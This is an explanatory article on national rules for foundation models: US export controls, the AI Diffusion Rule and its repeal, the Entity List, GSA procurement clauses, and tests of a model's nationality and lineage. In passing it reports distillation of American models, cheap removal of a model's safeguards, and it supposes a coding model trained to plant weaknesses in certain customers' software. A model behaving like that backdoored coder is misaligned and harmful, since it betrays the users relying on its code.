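# Trusted-nation and provenance requirements for foundation models, and controls on their transfer to countries of concern

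## Background: models, weights and the two kinds of national rule

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. Examples include OpenAI's GPT models from the United States and DeepSeek's models from China. Since 2023, legislators and governments, above all in the United States, have proposed or adopted rules based on the nationality of a model or of the people who want it. An *exclusion rule* keeps models from particular countries out of a government's systems or a country's market. A *transfer rule* limits which foreign countries, companies or people may receive or use a country's own models.

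Both kinds of rule require a list of countries. A *country of concern* is a state that a law names as an adversary or security risk, and the list varies by law. A *trusted country* is one whose companies get easier access, or whose models other governments accept, because officials judge its controls and alliances reliable.

How effective such rules can be depends on what a model consists of and how much of its capability an outsider can acquire without receiving a copy.

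### How developers make a foundation model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages. Developers first collect and clean a very large body of text, images or other data. The next stage is *pretraining*. The model is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers, and every connection between two units has a strength, called its *weight*. Developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network, and when its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the next output a little better. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a *base model*, which has broad abilities but is not specialised for any particular task.

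In *fine-tuning*, developers train the base model further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples (radiological images, for instance), or they reward the outputs they like and penalise the ones they don't. This stage takes less computing power than the initial training but much more human labour. Developers also use it to train a model to refuse dangerous requests. Last, they build the model into a product. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web access.

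One company need not do all of this. The same experts estimate that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a firm that starts from somebody else's base model avoids most of that cost. A product can therefore combine a Chinese base model with American fine-tuning and run in a data centre in a third country. A model's *provenance* is who trained it, where, under whose control, and from which earlier models and data. Its *lineage* is the part of its provenance that concerns earlier models.

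Everything a model learns in training is stored in its weights, which are numbers in a file. Anyone who has the file can run, copy and modify the model without the developer's permission or knowledge.

### Three ways to get a model's abilities

Holding the weights gives the most complete access to a model. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight* model, because the developer has published them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the developer cannot recall a model after publication, and users can remove its safeguards more easily and run it where no one is watching. In a joint report of November 2026, the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party put the cost of removing the safeguards from one recent Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing. Weights that a developer keeps private can also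 be stolen or transferred through a deal with a partner abroad.

Most people never handle weights. They use a *closed-weight* model, which is available only through its developer's service or a licensed host. The user's request travels over the internet to the host's computers, and the answer travels back. The host can see this traffic, turn a customer away and cut off an account. Anything the user puts in a request also ends up on somebody else's machines. A company can avoid this exposure by running an open-weight model on its own servers. Worries about data leaking to China are therefore much stronger for DeepSeek's app than for a local copy of DeepSeek's weights, though people often conflate the two.

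The remaining way is *distillation*, which means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" so that the student acquires some of the teacher's abilities. It works even when the teacher's weights are private. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading one. Because distillation needs an existing teacher, it helps others catch up with the best models but cannot by itself surpass them. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of large-scale distillation. The agencies alleged that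 these companies had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process and generate) from American systems since 2024.

A rule that covers one of these routes may leave the others open. If a government requires a licence to send weights abroad, a foreign company can still rent access to the model or distil it without receiving the weights.

### Exclusion and transfer

South Korea provides an ordinary example of exclusion. In February 2025 its foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked DeepSeek on government computers because they feared that the service would collect user data and leak information. The Korea Times mentioned the block in *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026), its report on the American order of October 2026. South Koreans outside those ministries could still use DeepSeek, as American businesses and private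 citizens can under the US order.

American exporters are following transfer rules whenever they check a foreign customer's name against a government list before shipping a product. These rules rarely involved models themselves until June 2026, when the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Egan, 2026) examines the legal basis for those controls.

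The two kinds of rule are easy to confuse because both sort by country, and for the United States the country is usually China. Politicians also combine them in the same bill. Senator Josh Hawley's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* has one subsection that would ban importing AI technology developed in China and another, directly beneath it, that would ban exporting AI technology to China. The same company can also be subject to both kinds of measure. Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, is on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. That listing restricts what Americans may send to Zhipu, but it does not stop an American firm from downloading Zhipu's open-weight models and building a product on them. An exclusion rule for the private market would have to prevent that.

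The two kinds of rule can have much the same effect despite opposite motives. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security and its partner committee, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. Such a Chinese transfer rule would force an American company that relies on those models to find an alternative, much as an American exclusion rule would.

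The two kinds of rule are meant to prevent different harms, though. An exclusion rule protects the people and institutions that would otherwise use a foreign model. Officials fear that the model will leak its users' data, bring its developer's slant or hidden faults into their work, or leave them dependent on a supplier that a hostile government controls. A transfer rule is about what others might do with a domestic model, such as breaking into computer networks or improving a weapon. A defence ministry might reasonably exclude a mediocre chatbot that stores every request on a server in Hangzhou, but the US government has little reason to care which other countries have it. American agencies may be glad to use a very capable American model and still not want a foreign army to have it.

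Mistakes also differ in whether they can be reversed. A government can usually remove a foreign product it has let in, if it is willing to pay. The House committees cite the 5-billion-dollar programme through which Congress funded the removal of network equipment made by the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. But a government cannot retrieve weights that a rival has copied, however much it spends.

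Some dangers fall outside both kinds of rule. In late September and early October 2026, more than a year and a half after the South Korean ministries had blocked DeepSeek, intruders breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the House committees, the attack used a Chinese-made tool for probing network defences that ran on a DeepSeek model. Blocking DeepSeek on ministry computers does not stop criminals from using it on their own. A South Korean transfer rule could not have helped either, because South Korea did not control the model.

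### The legal instruments

Governments have mostly based these rules on powers they already had. *Export controls* are laws that require a government licence before listed goods, software or technology go to foreign places or people. In the United States they rest on several statutes, surveyed in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2021). The most relevant here is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers *dual-use* items, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the dual-use controls and leads a process that includes the Departments of Defense, State and Energy (Congressional Research Service brief, January 2021). The bureau's Export Administration Regulations include a list of controlled items.

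The *Entity List* restricts exports by recipient instead of by item. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulation, officials may list a foreign party if they reasonably believe that it is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. They do not have to prove a crime. In its *Entity List FAQs* (2025), the bureau recommends that exporters routinely screen the parties to their transactions against the list, and warns of criminal and civil penalties for those who ignore the licence requirements.

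On the incoming side, a *supply-chain exclusion order* requires government agencies to remove a named supplier's products from their systems and stop buying them. Under the US Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, an interagency council recommends an order, and a department such as Homeland Security reviews the recommendation and issues the order. *Purchasing rules* are the broader conditions that a government attaches to its own contracts, and they can bind contractors as well as agencies. *Import powers* extend to the private market. In December 2025, the US government moved to restrict new foreign-made drone models and components, and a similar measure for AI would affect companies that have never sold anything to the government. *Investment powers* allow a government to block foreign purchases of its technology companies, or to forbid its own citizens from funding developers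 in a rival country.

Congress passed both 2018 acts before ChatGPT existed. Officials applying them to foundation models have to use categories meant for shipments, technical know-how and suppliers to cover a file that anyone may be able to download.

### From outgoing to incoming models

American lawmakers thought first about models leaving the country. On 8 September 2023 Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced a framework for AI legislation. Blumenthal chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee's panel on privacy and technology law, and Hawley was its senior Republican (Inside Privacy, *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*, 2023). Blumenthal's office published the one-page text, which mostly concerns a licensing regime under an independent oversight body, legal liability for harms, transparency, and the protection of consumers and children.

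In the outline's only sentence about other countries, the senators urged Congress to use sanctions, export controls and similar laws to limit the "transfer of advanced A.I. models", and of the hardware behind them, to China, Russia, other adversaries and countries engaged in gross human rights violations. The last category could include states friendly with Washington. The senators set no threshold for what counts as advanced and did not name the other adversaries. They also did not say whether transfer means only sending weights or also covers letting a foreigner use a model over the internet. These are minor omissions in a one-page outline, but a workable law would need to address each of them.

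The page contains nothing about importing foreign models. Its licensing proposal would have applied to companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models (its example is GPT-4), and it does not distinguish between American and foreign developers.

Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023. In September 2025 the two senators introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would keep an advanced model off the market until it met the bill's safety criteria, as Nextgov reported in *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The bill resembles the licensing part of their framework much more closely than the sentence about China and Russia. Restrictions on outgoing models had separately entered the regulations in January 2025 through the Biden administration's short-lived AI Diffusion Rule,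 which sorted countries by how freely they could obtain American chips and weights.

In the same month, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that works through a problem in intermediate steps before it answers. R1 was cheap and good, and American technology shares fell sharply. Large numbers of Americans now wanted to use a Chinese model. Hawley introduced his decoupling bill on 29 January. In *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*, his office presented the bill as a response to DeepSeek, which it called a "data-harvesting, low-cost AI model". The framework he had put his name to sixteen months earlier dealt only with exports, but the new bill put a ban on imports first.

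The bill is extremely broad. Its definition of AI technology covers anything that "could be used to contribute to" AI capabilities, and its examples include operating systems, hard drives and cloud services. It would forbid Americans to do AI research with Chinese universities and companies, and would fine an organisation that did so up to 100 million dollars. The definitions section takes its definition of "export" from the 2018 act but does not define "importation", so the bill leaves unclear whether someone in the United States who downloads Chinese weights has imported anything, which is the question R1 had just raised. The Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee, and it has not become law.

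By 2026 the argument for concern about incoming models was more developed. The House Committee on Homeland Security and its partner committee opened their investigation in April of that year and obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which develops the coding tool Cursor. In their foreword the chairmen compare Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment, which was cheap, good enough and already widespread by the time Washington acted. They wrote to persuade, and part of their evidence is classified, so outsiders cannot check all of it. The chairmen also stress that models are harder to trace than radios on a mast, because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside other products without disclosing its origin. The committees found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely, mainly for their price,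 their performance and the freedom to customise them, and that much of this use is hard to track.

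## Which countries count as trusted or of concern

The United States has several lists of hostile states, which Congress and government departments drew up at different times for different purposes. People writing AI rules have borrowed whichever seemed to fit, most often one of three. *Country Group D:5*, a category in the Export Administration Regulations, is used mainly in transfer rules. "Foreign adversary", a term in the Commerce Department's supply-chain regulations, and "covered nation", a term in defence law, appear mostly in exclusion rules. The table lists the countries in each as of 2025.

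| | Country Group D:5 | "Foreign adversary" | "Covered nation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | About two dozen states under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Belarus, Cuba, Venezuela, Iraq, Lebanon, Haiti and Somalia | China (with Hong Kong), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and the Maduro government of Venezuela | China, Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| Legal basis | Export Administration Regulations, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Executive Order 13873 of 2019 and the Commerce regulations that carry it out | Section 4872 of title 10 of the US Code |
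| Original purpose | Applying arms embargoes to dual-use exports | Letting Commerce block risky foreign information technology in the United States | Stopping the Defense Department from buying magnets, tungsten and similar materials from rivals |
| Who can change it | Commerce, following the State Department's embargo decisions | The Secretary of Commerce | Congress |

China is on all three lists, so for most AI questions the choice of list makes little difference. It matters more for some other countries. Haiti and Somalia are in D:5 because of arms embargoes, not concerns about frontier AI, so a State Department decision about conventional weapons can change who may buy AI chips. The same label can also cover different countries. In the 2024 law that ordered TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app, "foreign adversary" countries are those on the covered-nation list, so Cuba is a foreign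 adversary under the Commerce regulations but not under the TikTok law.

All of these lists name opponents. In January 2025 the Biden administration tried something more ambitious and sorted the whole world, friends included.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, appeared five days before President Biden left office. Earlier controls had aimed to keep even small numbers of advanced chips from a few hostile countries. Officials now worried about large clusters anywhere, because Chinese companies had been buying controlled chips through subsidiaries in third countries, and because a thief can copy model weights and send them around the world in moments. The Bureau therefore required a licence to send advanced chips, or the weights of the most powerful closed models, to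 any buyer in any country, and then relaxed the requirement country by country.

Eighteen partners got the easiest terms: Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, Norway and ten members of the European Union (Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden). The Bureau gave two criteria for choosing them. The government had to have measures against the diversion of advanced technology, and the country had to have an "ecosystem" in which firms would use advanced AI to further the security and foreign policy interests it shared with the United States. An outsider could check the first against a country's laws and enforcement record. The second is a political judgement, and the Bureau published no country-by-country assessment showing how it reached that judgement.

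Companies based in the 18 could generally buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would meet certain conditions, such as not renting outsiders enough computing power to train a frontier model. The Bureau kept its existing strict rules for D:5 and for Macau, which is not part of D:5. All other countries, well over a hundred, fell in between, including India, Israel, Switzerland, Singapore, Poland and the United Arab Emirates.

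The Bureau capped how many chips each middle country could import. It measured the cap in "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Each country could import 790 million units from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A government that gave Washington suitable security assurances could have its cap doubled. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer, did not count toward the cap. A company that passed an intensive security review had a separate, much higher cap, which rose to the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s per country by 2027. The Bureau set these company caps about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

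Trusted companies that wanted a single authorisation to build data centres around the world could put no more than a quarter of their AI computing power outside the trusted countries, and no more than 7% in any single country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

The Bureau created a new classification number for controlled items, 4E091, to cover the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations. The count included fine-tuning but not data collection. The Bureau chose training computation because it tracks a model's abilities fairly well and developers fix it in advance, but conceded that better measures might emerge. Exports to the 18 partners could use an exception if the recipient met security standards for storing the weights. All other destinations faced a *presumption of denial*, which means that officials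 refuse an application unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. The middle group had no ration for weights, so a company based in Switzerland would have faced the same presumption as one based in China.

The Bureau deliberately put no new restrictions on using a model over the internet, so a Swiss bank could still have been a customer of OpenAI. It also left open weights uncontrolled because it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. A company could also train an open-weight model further and keep the result private without coming under control, as long as the extra training used no more than 2×10^25 operations or a quarter of the number used in the original training, whichever was higher.

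A further exemption raised the threshold as open-weight models improved. A closed model less capable than the best open-weight model needed no licence, since anyone with bad intentions could download the open one. The Bureau did not require the open model to be American, so a Chinese laboratory that published a strong enough model would have freed every weaker American model from control.

The rule also covered models that Americans had no part in making. Under a *foreign direct product rule*, the United States claims jurisdiction over goods made abroad with American technology, and the Bureau applied this to weights. If a developer in São Paulo trained a closed model past the threshold on controlled chips, the weights became subject to American export law, even if all its engineers and training data were Brazilian. Almost all large training runs outside China use such chips. Developers did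 not always need a licence, since the same exceptions applied. But a Brazilian developer could not have used those exceptions to send its weights to its own data centre in Argentina.

### Objections, non-enforcement and repeal

The list left 17 of the European Union's 27 member states outside the trusted group, although goods move between all 27 without customs checks. Two European commissioners, Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič, protested as soon as the White House announced the rule, arguing that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland's government also objected. Few middle-tier countries had close to 50,000 H100s at the time, so the immediate harm was probably small. They were hurt more by their ranking and by the prospect of needing US permission to grow.

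Exporters were due to comply with the rule's main requirements from 15 May 2025. On 13 May, after protests from industry and American allies, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce them. The Commerce Department complained that the rule would have downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status".

For the next eighteen months the rule stayed on the books but had almost no effect. The Bureau sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed the press release announcing that Commerce would not enforce the rule. It concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the Diffusion Rule remained legally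 in effect, and that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

The Diffusion Rule formally ended on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. The new rule rescinded it and tightened chip controls in other ways. It also removed 4E091, the control list's only entry for model weights, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A few parts of the Diffusion Rule remain, including an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for chips.

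In place of the worldwide licence, the Bureau added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries for which advanced chips need a licence, because it considers the risk of diversion through them higher than normal. None of the five is an adversary in any of the senses in the table, and Thailand is a treaty ally. The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

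### Four tests of a company's nationality

An exporter with the right list of countries still has to decide which country a buyer belongs to. For example, a data centre operator in Kuala Lumpur might have its head office in Singapore and its parent company in Shenzhen. It would be Malaysian by location, Singaporean by headquarters and Chinese by *ultimate parent*, the company at the top of the corporate chain. A fourth test, based on who owns 50% or more of the shares, could give a different country again.

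Location is the easiest criterion to check and to get around. Since November 2023 the Bureau has therefore also required a licence to send advanced chips to any company that is headquartered in D:5 or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is, wherever the company itself is located. The Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to another part of the regulations. When Commerce stopped enforcing that rule, some exporters wondered whether the older requirement had lapsed too. On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it still applied.

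Chinese firms may have obtained many chips this way by then. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China to buy* relays a South China Morning Post report that Chinese AI firms had bought chips through subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia. One unnamed source put the number in the hundreds of thousands, which is weak evidence for so large a figure. The report described these purchases as legal, but under the Bureau's interpretation they had always needed a licence. The Bureau nevertheless told "bona fide" data centre operators that they could keep using the chips they had until further notice.

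The parent test leaves unclear whether a company can have more than one ultimate parent. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) points out that lawyers have asked about this since 2023 and that the guidance does not settle it. A joint venture owned equally by a Chinese and a Saudi company would need a licence if it can have two ultimate parents. If it can have only one, the exporter has to choose, and may well choose the Saudi company.

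Ownership tests come from financial sanctions, where the Treasury Department has long treated a company as sanctioned if sanctioned parties own at least half of it. Commerce's lists had no such test. A subsidiary of a company on the Entity List could keep buying American goods as long as it was not listed itself, as the law firm Fenwick notes in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule*. On 29 September 2025 the Bureau closed this gap with its *affiliates rule*. According to Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One-Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025), the rule extended restrictions to any company in which parties on the Entity List, or on a similar list of military buyers, held 50% or more, individually or combined. A subsidiary owned 30% by one listed firm and 20% by another would therefore have been restricted.

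The affiliates rule depended on whether a company's owners were on a list, not on which country they came from. It applied to a German company with a listed majority owner, but not to a company wholly owned by Chinese investors if none of them was listed. Anthropic's ownership restriction on its customers does depend on the owners' country.

The rule was in force for six weeks. After President Trump met President Xi in South Korea, Washington suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, and China suspended restrictions it had announced in October on exports of rare earths and permanent magnets, as the law firm Blank Rome reports in *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*. The suspension applies to affiliates in every country, including those with no connection to China. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion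 of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended it to 10 January 2027. Until then, the listing restrictions apply only to the names and addresses on the lists. The Bureau had presented the 50% test as a security measure, but the government was willing to suspend it in exchange for access to Chinese exports, and exporters cannot be sure that it will return.

### Singapore, Abu Dhabi and Warsaw

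An AI company founded by engineers in Beijing could move to Singapore and pass the headquarters, parent and ownership tests if its top managers work there, its holding company is also run from there, and none of its investors is on a list. Until November 2026 it would have passed the location test as well. It now needs a licence for advanced chips, but so does any other company in Singapore without an American headquarters or parent, even one that has never had any connection to China. None of the four tests takes account of the founders' nationality, a research team still in Beijing or a Chinese investor with a 40% stake. The November rule also requires chip exporters and data centres to check their customers for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in D:5 or Macau, but finding a minority stake does not by itself make the company Chinese.

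A data centre's customers sometimes matter more than its owners. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports on Megaspeed, a data centre company with an office in Singapore that is suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. A wholly Singaporean company could sell the same access. The Bureau now applies the headquarters and parent tests to a data centre's customers too. If an exporter knows that a data centre will supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of processing performance, equal to roughly 760 H100s, the chips need a licence wherever the data centre is.

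The United Arab Emirates is harder to classify. It is on none of the three lists in the table, and a state-backed company in Abu Dhabi with an Emirati headquarters, an Emirati parent and no listed owners counts as Emirati under all four tests. American officials have worried about ties that these tests do not cover. G42, the country's leading AI company, once held stakes in Chinese technology firms and used Huawei equipment. It sold the stakes and agreed to remove the equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. No formal test required either step, but chips for the Emirates need an export licence, and American officials could bargain over its terms. Washington has in effect decided to trust G42, on conditions, without deciding whether to trust the country. In November 2025 Commerce approved the sale to G42 of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, which is more computing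 power than the Diffusion Rule's basic ration would have given the whole country through 2027.

Poland is the opposite case. It belongs to both NATO and the EU, and a Warsaw company with Polish owners and no Chinese customers passes every test. Under the Diffusion Rule, that company would still have had to buy chips within Poland's national quota, and a request for a frontier model's weights would have met a presumption of denial. A French company could have received the same weights at a data centre in Warsaw, because the exception depended on where a company was headquartered. The Bureau never publicly argued that Polish controls on re-exports were weaker than Belgian ones, though they may have been. With the rule gone, the Polish company can buy advanced chips without a licence.

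## What makes a model foreign

A government that wants to keep out foreign models has to classify the models themselves, whereas a chip exporter only has to classify companies. A model can have a more mixed background than the company that sells it. An American firm might take a Chinese base model, train it further in Texas on examples generated by a third company's model, and sell the result under a new name. Any of five facts could decide such a product's nationality, and they often point to different countries: where the training ran, where the developer is based, who controls the developer, which base model it descends from, and whose data or outputs it was trained on.

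### Five tests of origin

Under a *location test*, a model belongs to the country where the computers that trained it were located. This is useful if officials fear that someone tampered with the training or copied the weights, since local spies and data centre staff can get access to the machines. But the location has little effect on the finished model, because the same code and data produce much the same weights in Kuala Lumpur as in Shenzhen. A model that a Chinese laboratory trained on rented chips in Malaysia would count as Malaysian. If pretraining and fine-tuning take place in different countries, officials also have to decide which stage counts.

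A *headquarters test* assigns a model to the country where its developer is based or incorporated. It addresses the risk that a government can legally compel a company on its territory to hand over users' data or change how its service behaves. That risk is small when a user runs downloaded weights without the developer's help. The test also misses foreign ownership, as when a developer in California has a parent company in Beijing.

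A *control test* catches that developer because it depends on who can give the company orders, whether a parent, a majority shareholder or a government. The ultimate-parent rule for chip buyers is a control test. Control matters most for products that change after purchase, since an owner can influence the next update without any change to the vendor named in the contract. But an independent American company with American shareholders passes the test no matter which base model it started from.

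The *lineage test* gives a model the nationality of its base model. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so a political slant, a security weakness or a hidden instruction in those weights may survive in the product. Lineage also indicates dependence, because a firm that builds on a Chinese base may need a Chinese company for the next version. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security and its partner committee, new licences already require some large commercial users of Chinese models to negotiate separate agreements. The test doesn't show where users' data goes or distinguish a light adjustment from a long retraining, and it works only if somebody can establish the model's ancestry.

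A *training-data test* depends on whose data or outputs the model learned from. It is the only one of the five tests that takes distillation into account. But it has no natural threshold, and nearly every large model has learned from web pages written in dozens of countries, so without a set threshold nearly all of them would count as foreign everywhere.

### The General Services Administration's first definition

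The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchasing contracts for agencies across the US government, proposed a definition on 6 March 2026 in draft contract clause 552.239-7001, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft allowed contractors to use only "American AI Systems", which it defined in one line as systems "developed and produced in the United States". It prohibited foreign systems, including any AI components "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities".

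The one-line definition seems to test location. The prohibition adds headquarters, control and lineage without separating them, and a product that failed on any of these was barred. GSA did not define "component", so a software library from a British company might have counted as one. GSA also did not use a list of countries of concern, so the prohibition applied to French models as well as Chinese ones.

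GSA took its definition from an April 2025 memo from the White House budget office. That memo made it policy to "maximize" the use of AI developed and produced in the United States, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) notes, and the March draft turned this preference into a ban.

Contractors objected quickly. Coalition for Government Procurement's *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001*, from an association of companies that sell to the government, lists four situations that the definition left open:

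- a workforce split equally between the United States and another country
- a supply chain with any international component in it
- a company with its headquarters abroad but substantial business in the United States
- an American company whose model is located outside the country

Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Richards (2026) complained in *Response to Proposed GSAR Clause* that the definition did not address ownership, headquarters, foreign investment or the location of training data, and added that a company often cannot verify where an open-source model came from. The Chamber has a commercial interest in loose rules, but these are ordinary situations that a contracting officer would soon have met. The Chamber also warned that European officials could cite the clause to defend their own rules on keeping data at home, which Washington has been trying to get them to relax.

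The two groups suggested different changes. The Chamber wanted risk tiers that would restrict foreign AI in sensitive uses and allow waivers. The Coalition for Government Procurement proposed judging a model by who controls it and where its weights are hosted and run, without tracing every component. That would be much easier to check and would deal well with leaks of government data. But an American company that hosted a Chinese base model in Virginia would pass, so the proposal would not protect against faults in the weights.

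### From a ban to a preference

GSA published a new draft, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), on 17 June and took comments until 3 August. The draft covered only large language models that process government data. In place of the ban, it required contractors to maximise their use of models that met a set of criteria, which the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) groups under three headings.

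The first criterion required a company incorporated in the United States, and subject to its law, to develop, manage and operate the model. The second required that no foreign government be able to force the disclosure of government data, or of operational details that would compromise the model's security. Companies under the direction, influence or control of an adversary government could not develop or operate the core model, the data storage or the part that generates outputs. GSA defined "adversary" using the Commerce Department's list of foreign adversaries, so France and Britain were no longer in the same position as China. The remaining criterion allowed incidental foreign components, such as open-source software and published research, if they did not create security or foreign-control risks.

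Law firms differed over how strict this was. Holland & Knight read freedom from adversary control as part of a preference, one of the features of the models that contractors should use as much as possible. Parker Poe (2026) describes it as mandatory for every model. The difference matters a great deal to a company whose product uses a Chinese base model.

GSA also asked the public whether the draft dealt with foreign owners who could covertly change a model's outputs while the contracting company stayed the same. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reproduces the question. A test based on where the company is headquartered would not detect such influence, but one based on who controls the company might.

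PSC (2026), a contractors' association, welcomed the move towards screening foreign ownership by risk. It called the draft's "flowdown" duties, which a contractor has to write into its agreements with suppliers, unworkable for developers of open-weight models. A developer that posts weights on the internet may have no agreement with the contractor. Nvidia's head of external affairs, Bruce Andrews, wrote that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship", according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. That principle is right for leaks but wrong for a coding model whose author has trained it to leave weaknesses in certain customers' software, since that model could do damage without leaking any data.

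GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a *class deviation*, a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use it immediately, and it became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October 2026. Formal rulemaking will follow, with another round of public comment. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause applies when the government buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, but not to a contractor's purely internal tools.

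The final clause still has requirements on origin, ownership, jurisdiction and foreign control, but contractors need not pass them down for open-source components or for a "fully open model", one whose developer has published its architecture, weights, code and training data for inspection. Models whose developers publish only the weights are not exempt, as Will points out, and these include the best-known Chinese models. The distinction is sensible because outsiders can examine what went into a fully open model. But the exemption does not depend on nationality, so a Beijing laboratory that published everything would qualify, while an American one that kept its training data private would not. The main contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause whether or not the exemption applies.

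### Could fine-tuning change a model's nationality?

Under the US Trade Agreements Act of 1979, which governs many federal purchases, a product made in several countries is treated as coming from the last one where it underwent a *substantial transformation*. This is work that turns it into a new article of commerce with a different name, character or use. GSA's March draft did not specify whether "produced" referred to this test. Crowell & Moring raised the question and suggested that for software, the transformation might occur when the code is compiled, or converted from the instructions programmers write into a form a computer can run.

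Fine-tuning could meet the test in some cases. If an American hospital company takes a general Chinese model and trains it to do nothing but read X-rays, the product has a new name, a new character and a new use. A coding assistant built on a model that already writes good code is a weaker case. Its name is new, but a company can easily rename a model. Whether its character is new depends on how much of the original behaviour remains, and customs officers have no established way to measure that.

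The comparison with compiling is less helpful than it looks. The nearest equivalent for a model is converting its weights to a different number format so that they run on other chips. An engineer can do this in hours, and the model keeps nearly everything it has learned. If that counted as a transformation, Moonshot's Kimi could become an American product by being converted in the United States. It could also become a Singaporean product by being converted in Singapore, and the Trade Agreements Act generally lets Singapore's products compete for federal contracts on equal terms with American ones.

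Customs law assigns a product to the place where it was last made into something new, which is a reasonable basis for charging tariffs or favouring a trading partner's industry. But a security official wants to know whether a particular danger survived the work. A table made in Ohio from imported timber is American, but if the timber had woodworm, the table has it too. The substantial transformation test could therefore serve a "buy American" policy fairly well and still be a poor guide to which models an intelligence agency should run.

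### Composer 2

Anysphere offers a model called Composer 2 in its coding tool, Cursor. The company built Composer 2 from Kimi, a model by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, according to a CNBC report relayed in Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies*.

The result of the location test is mixed. Moonshot did the pretraining, in China or on machines it rented elsewhere, and Cursor did the later training, presumably in the United States. The model is American by headquarters and control, and SpaceX's $60 billion purchase of Cursor does not change that. It is Chinese by lineage. The training data is of mixed origin. If US agencies are right that Moonshot distilled American models, some of the ability Cursor got from Kimi originally came from American laboratories.

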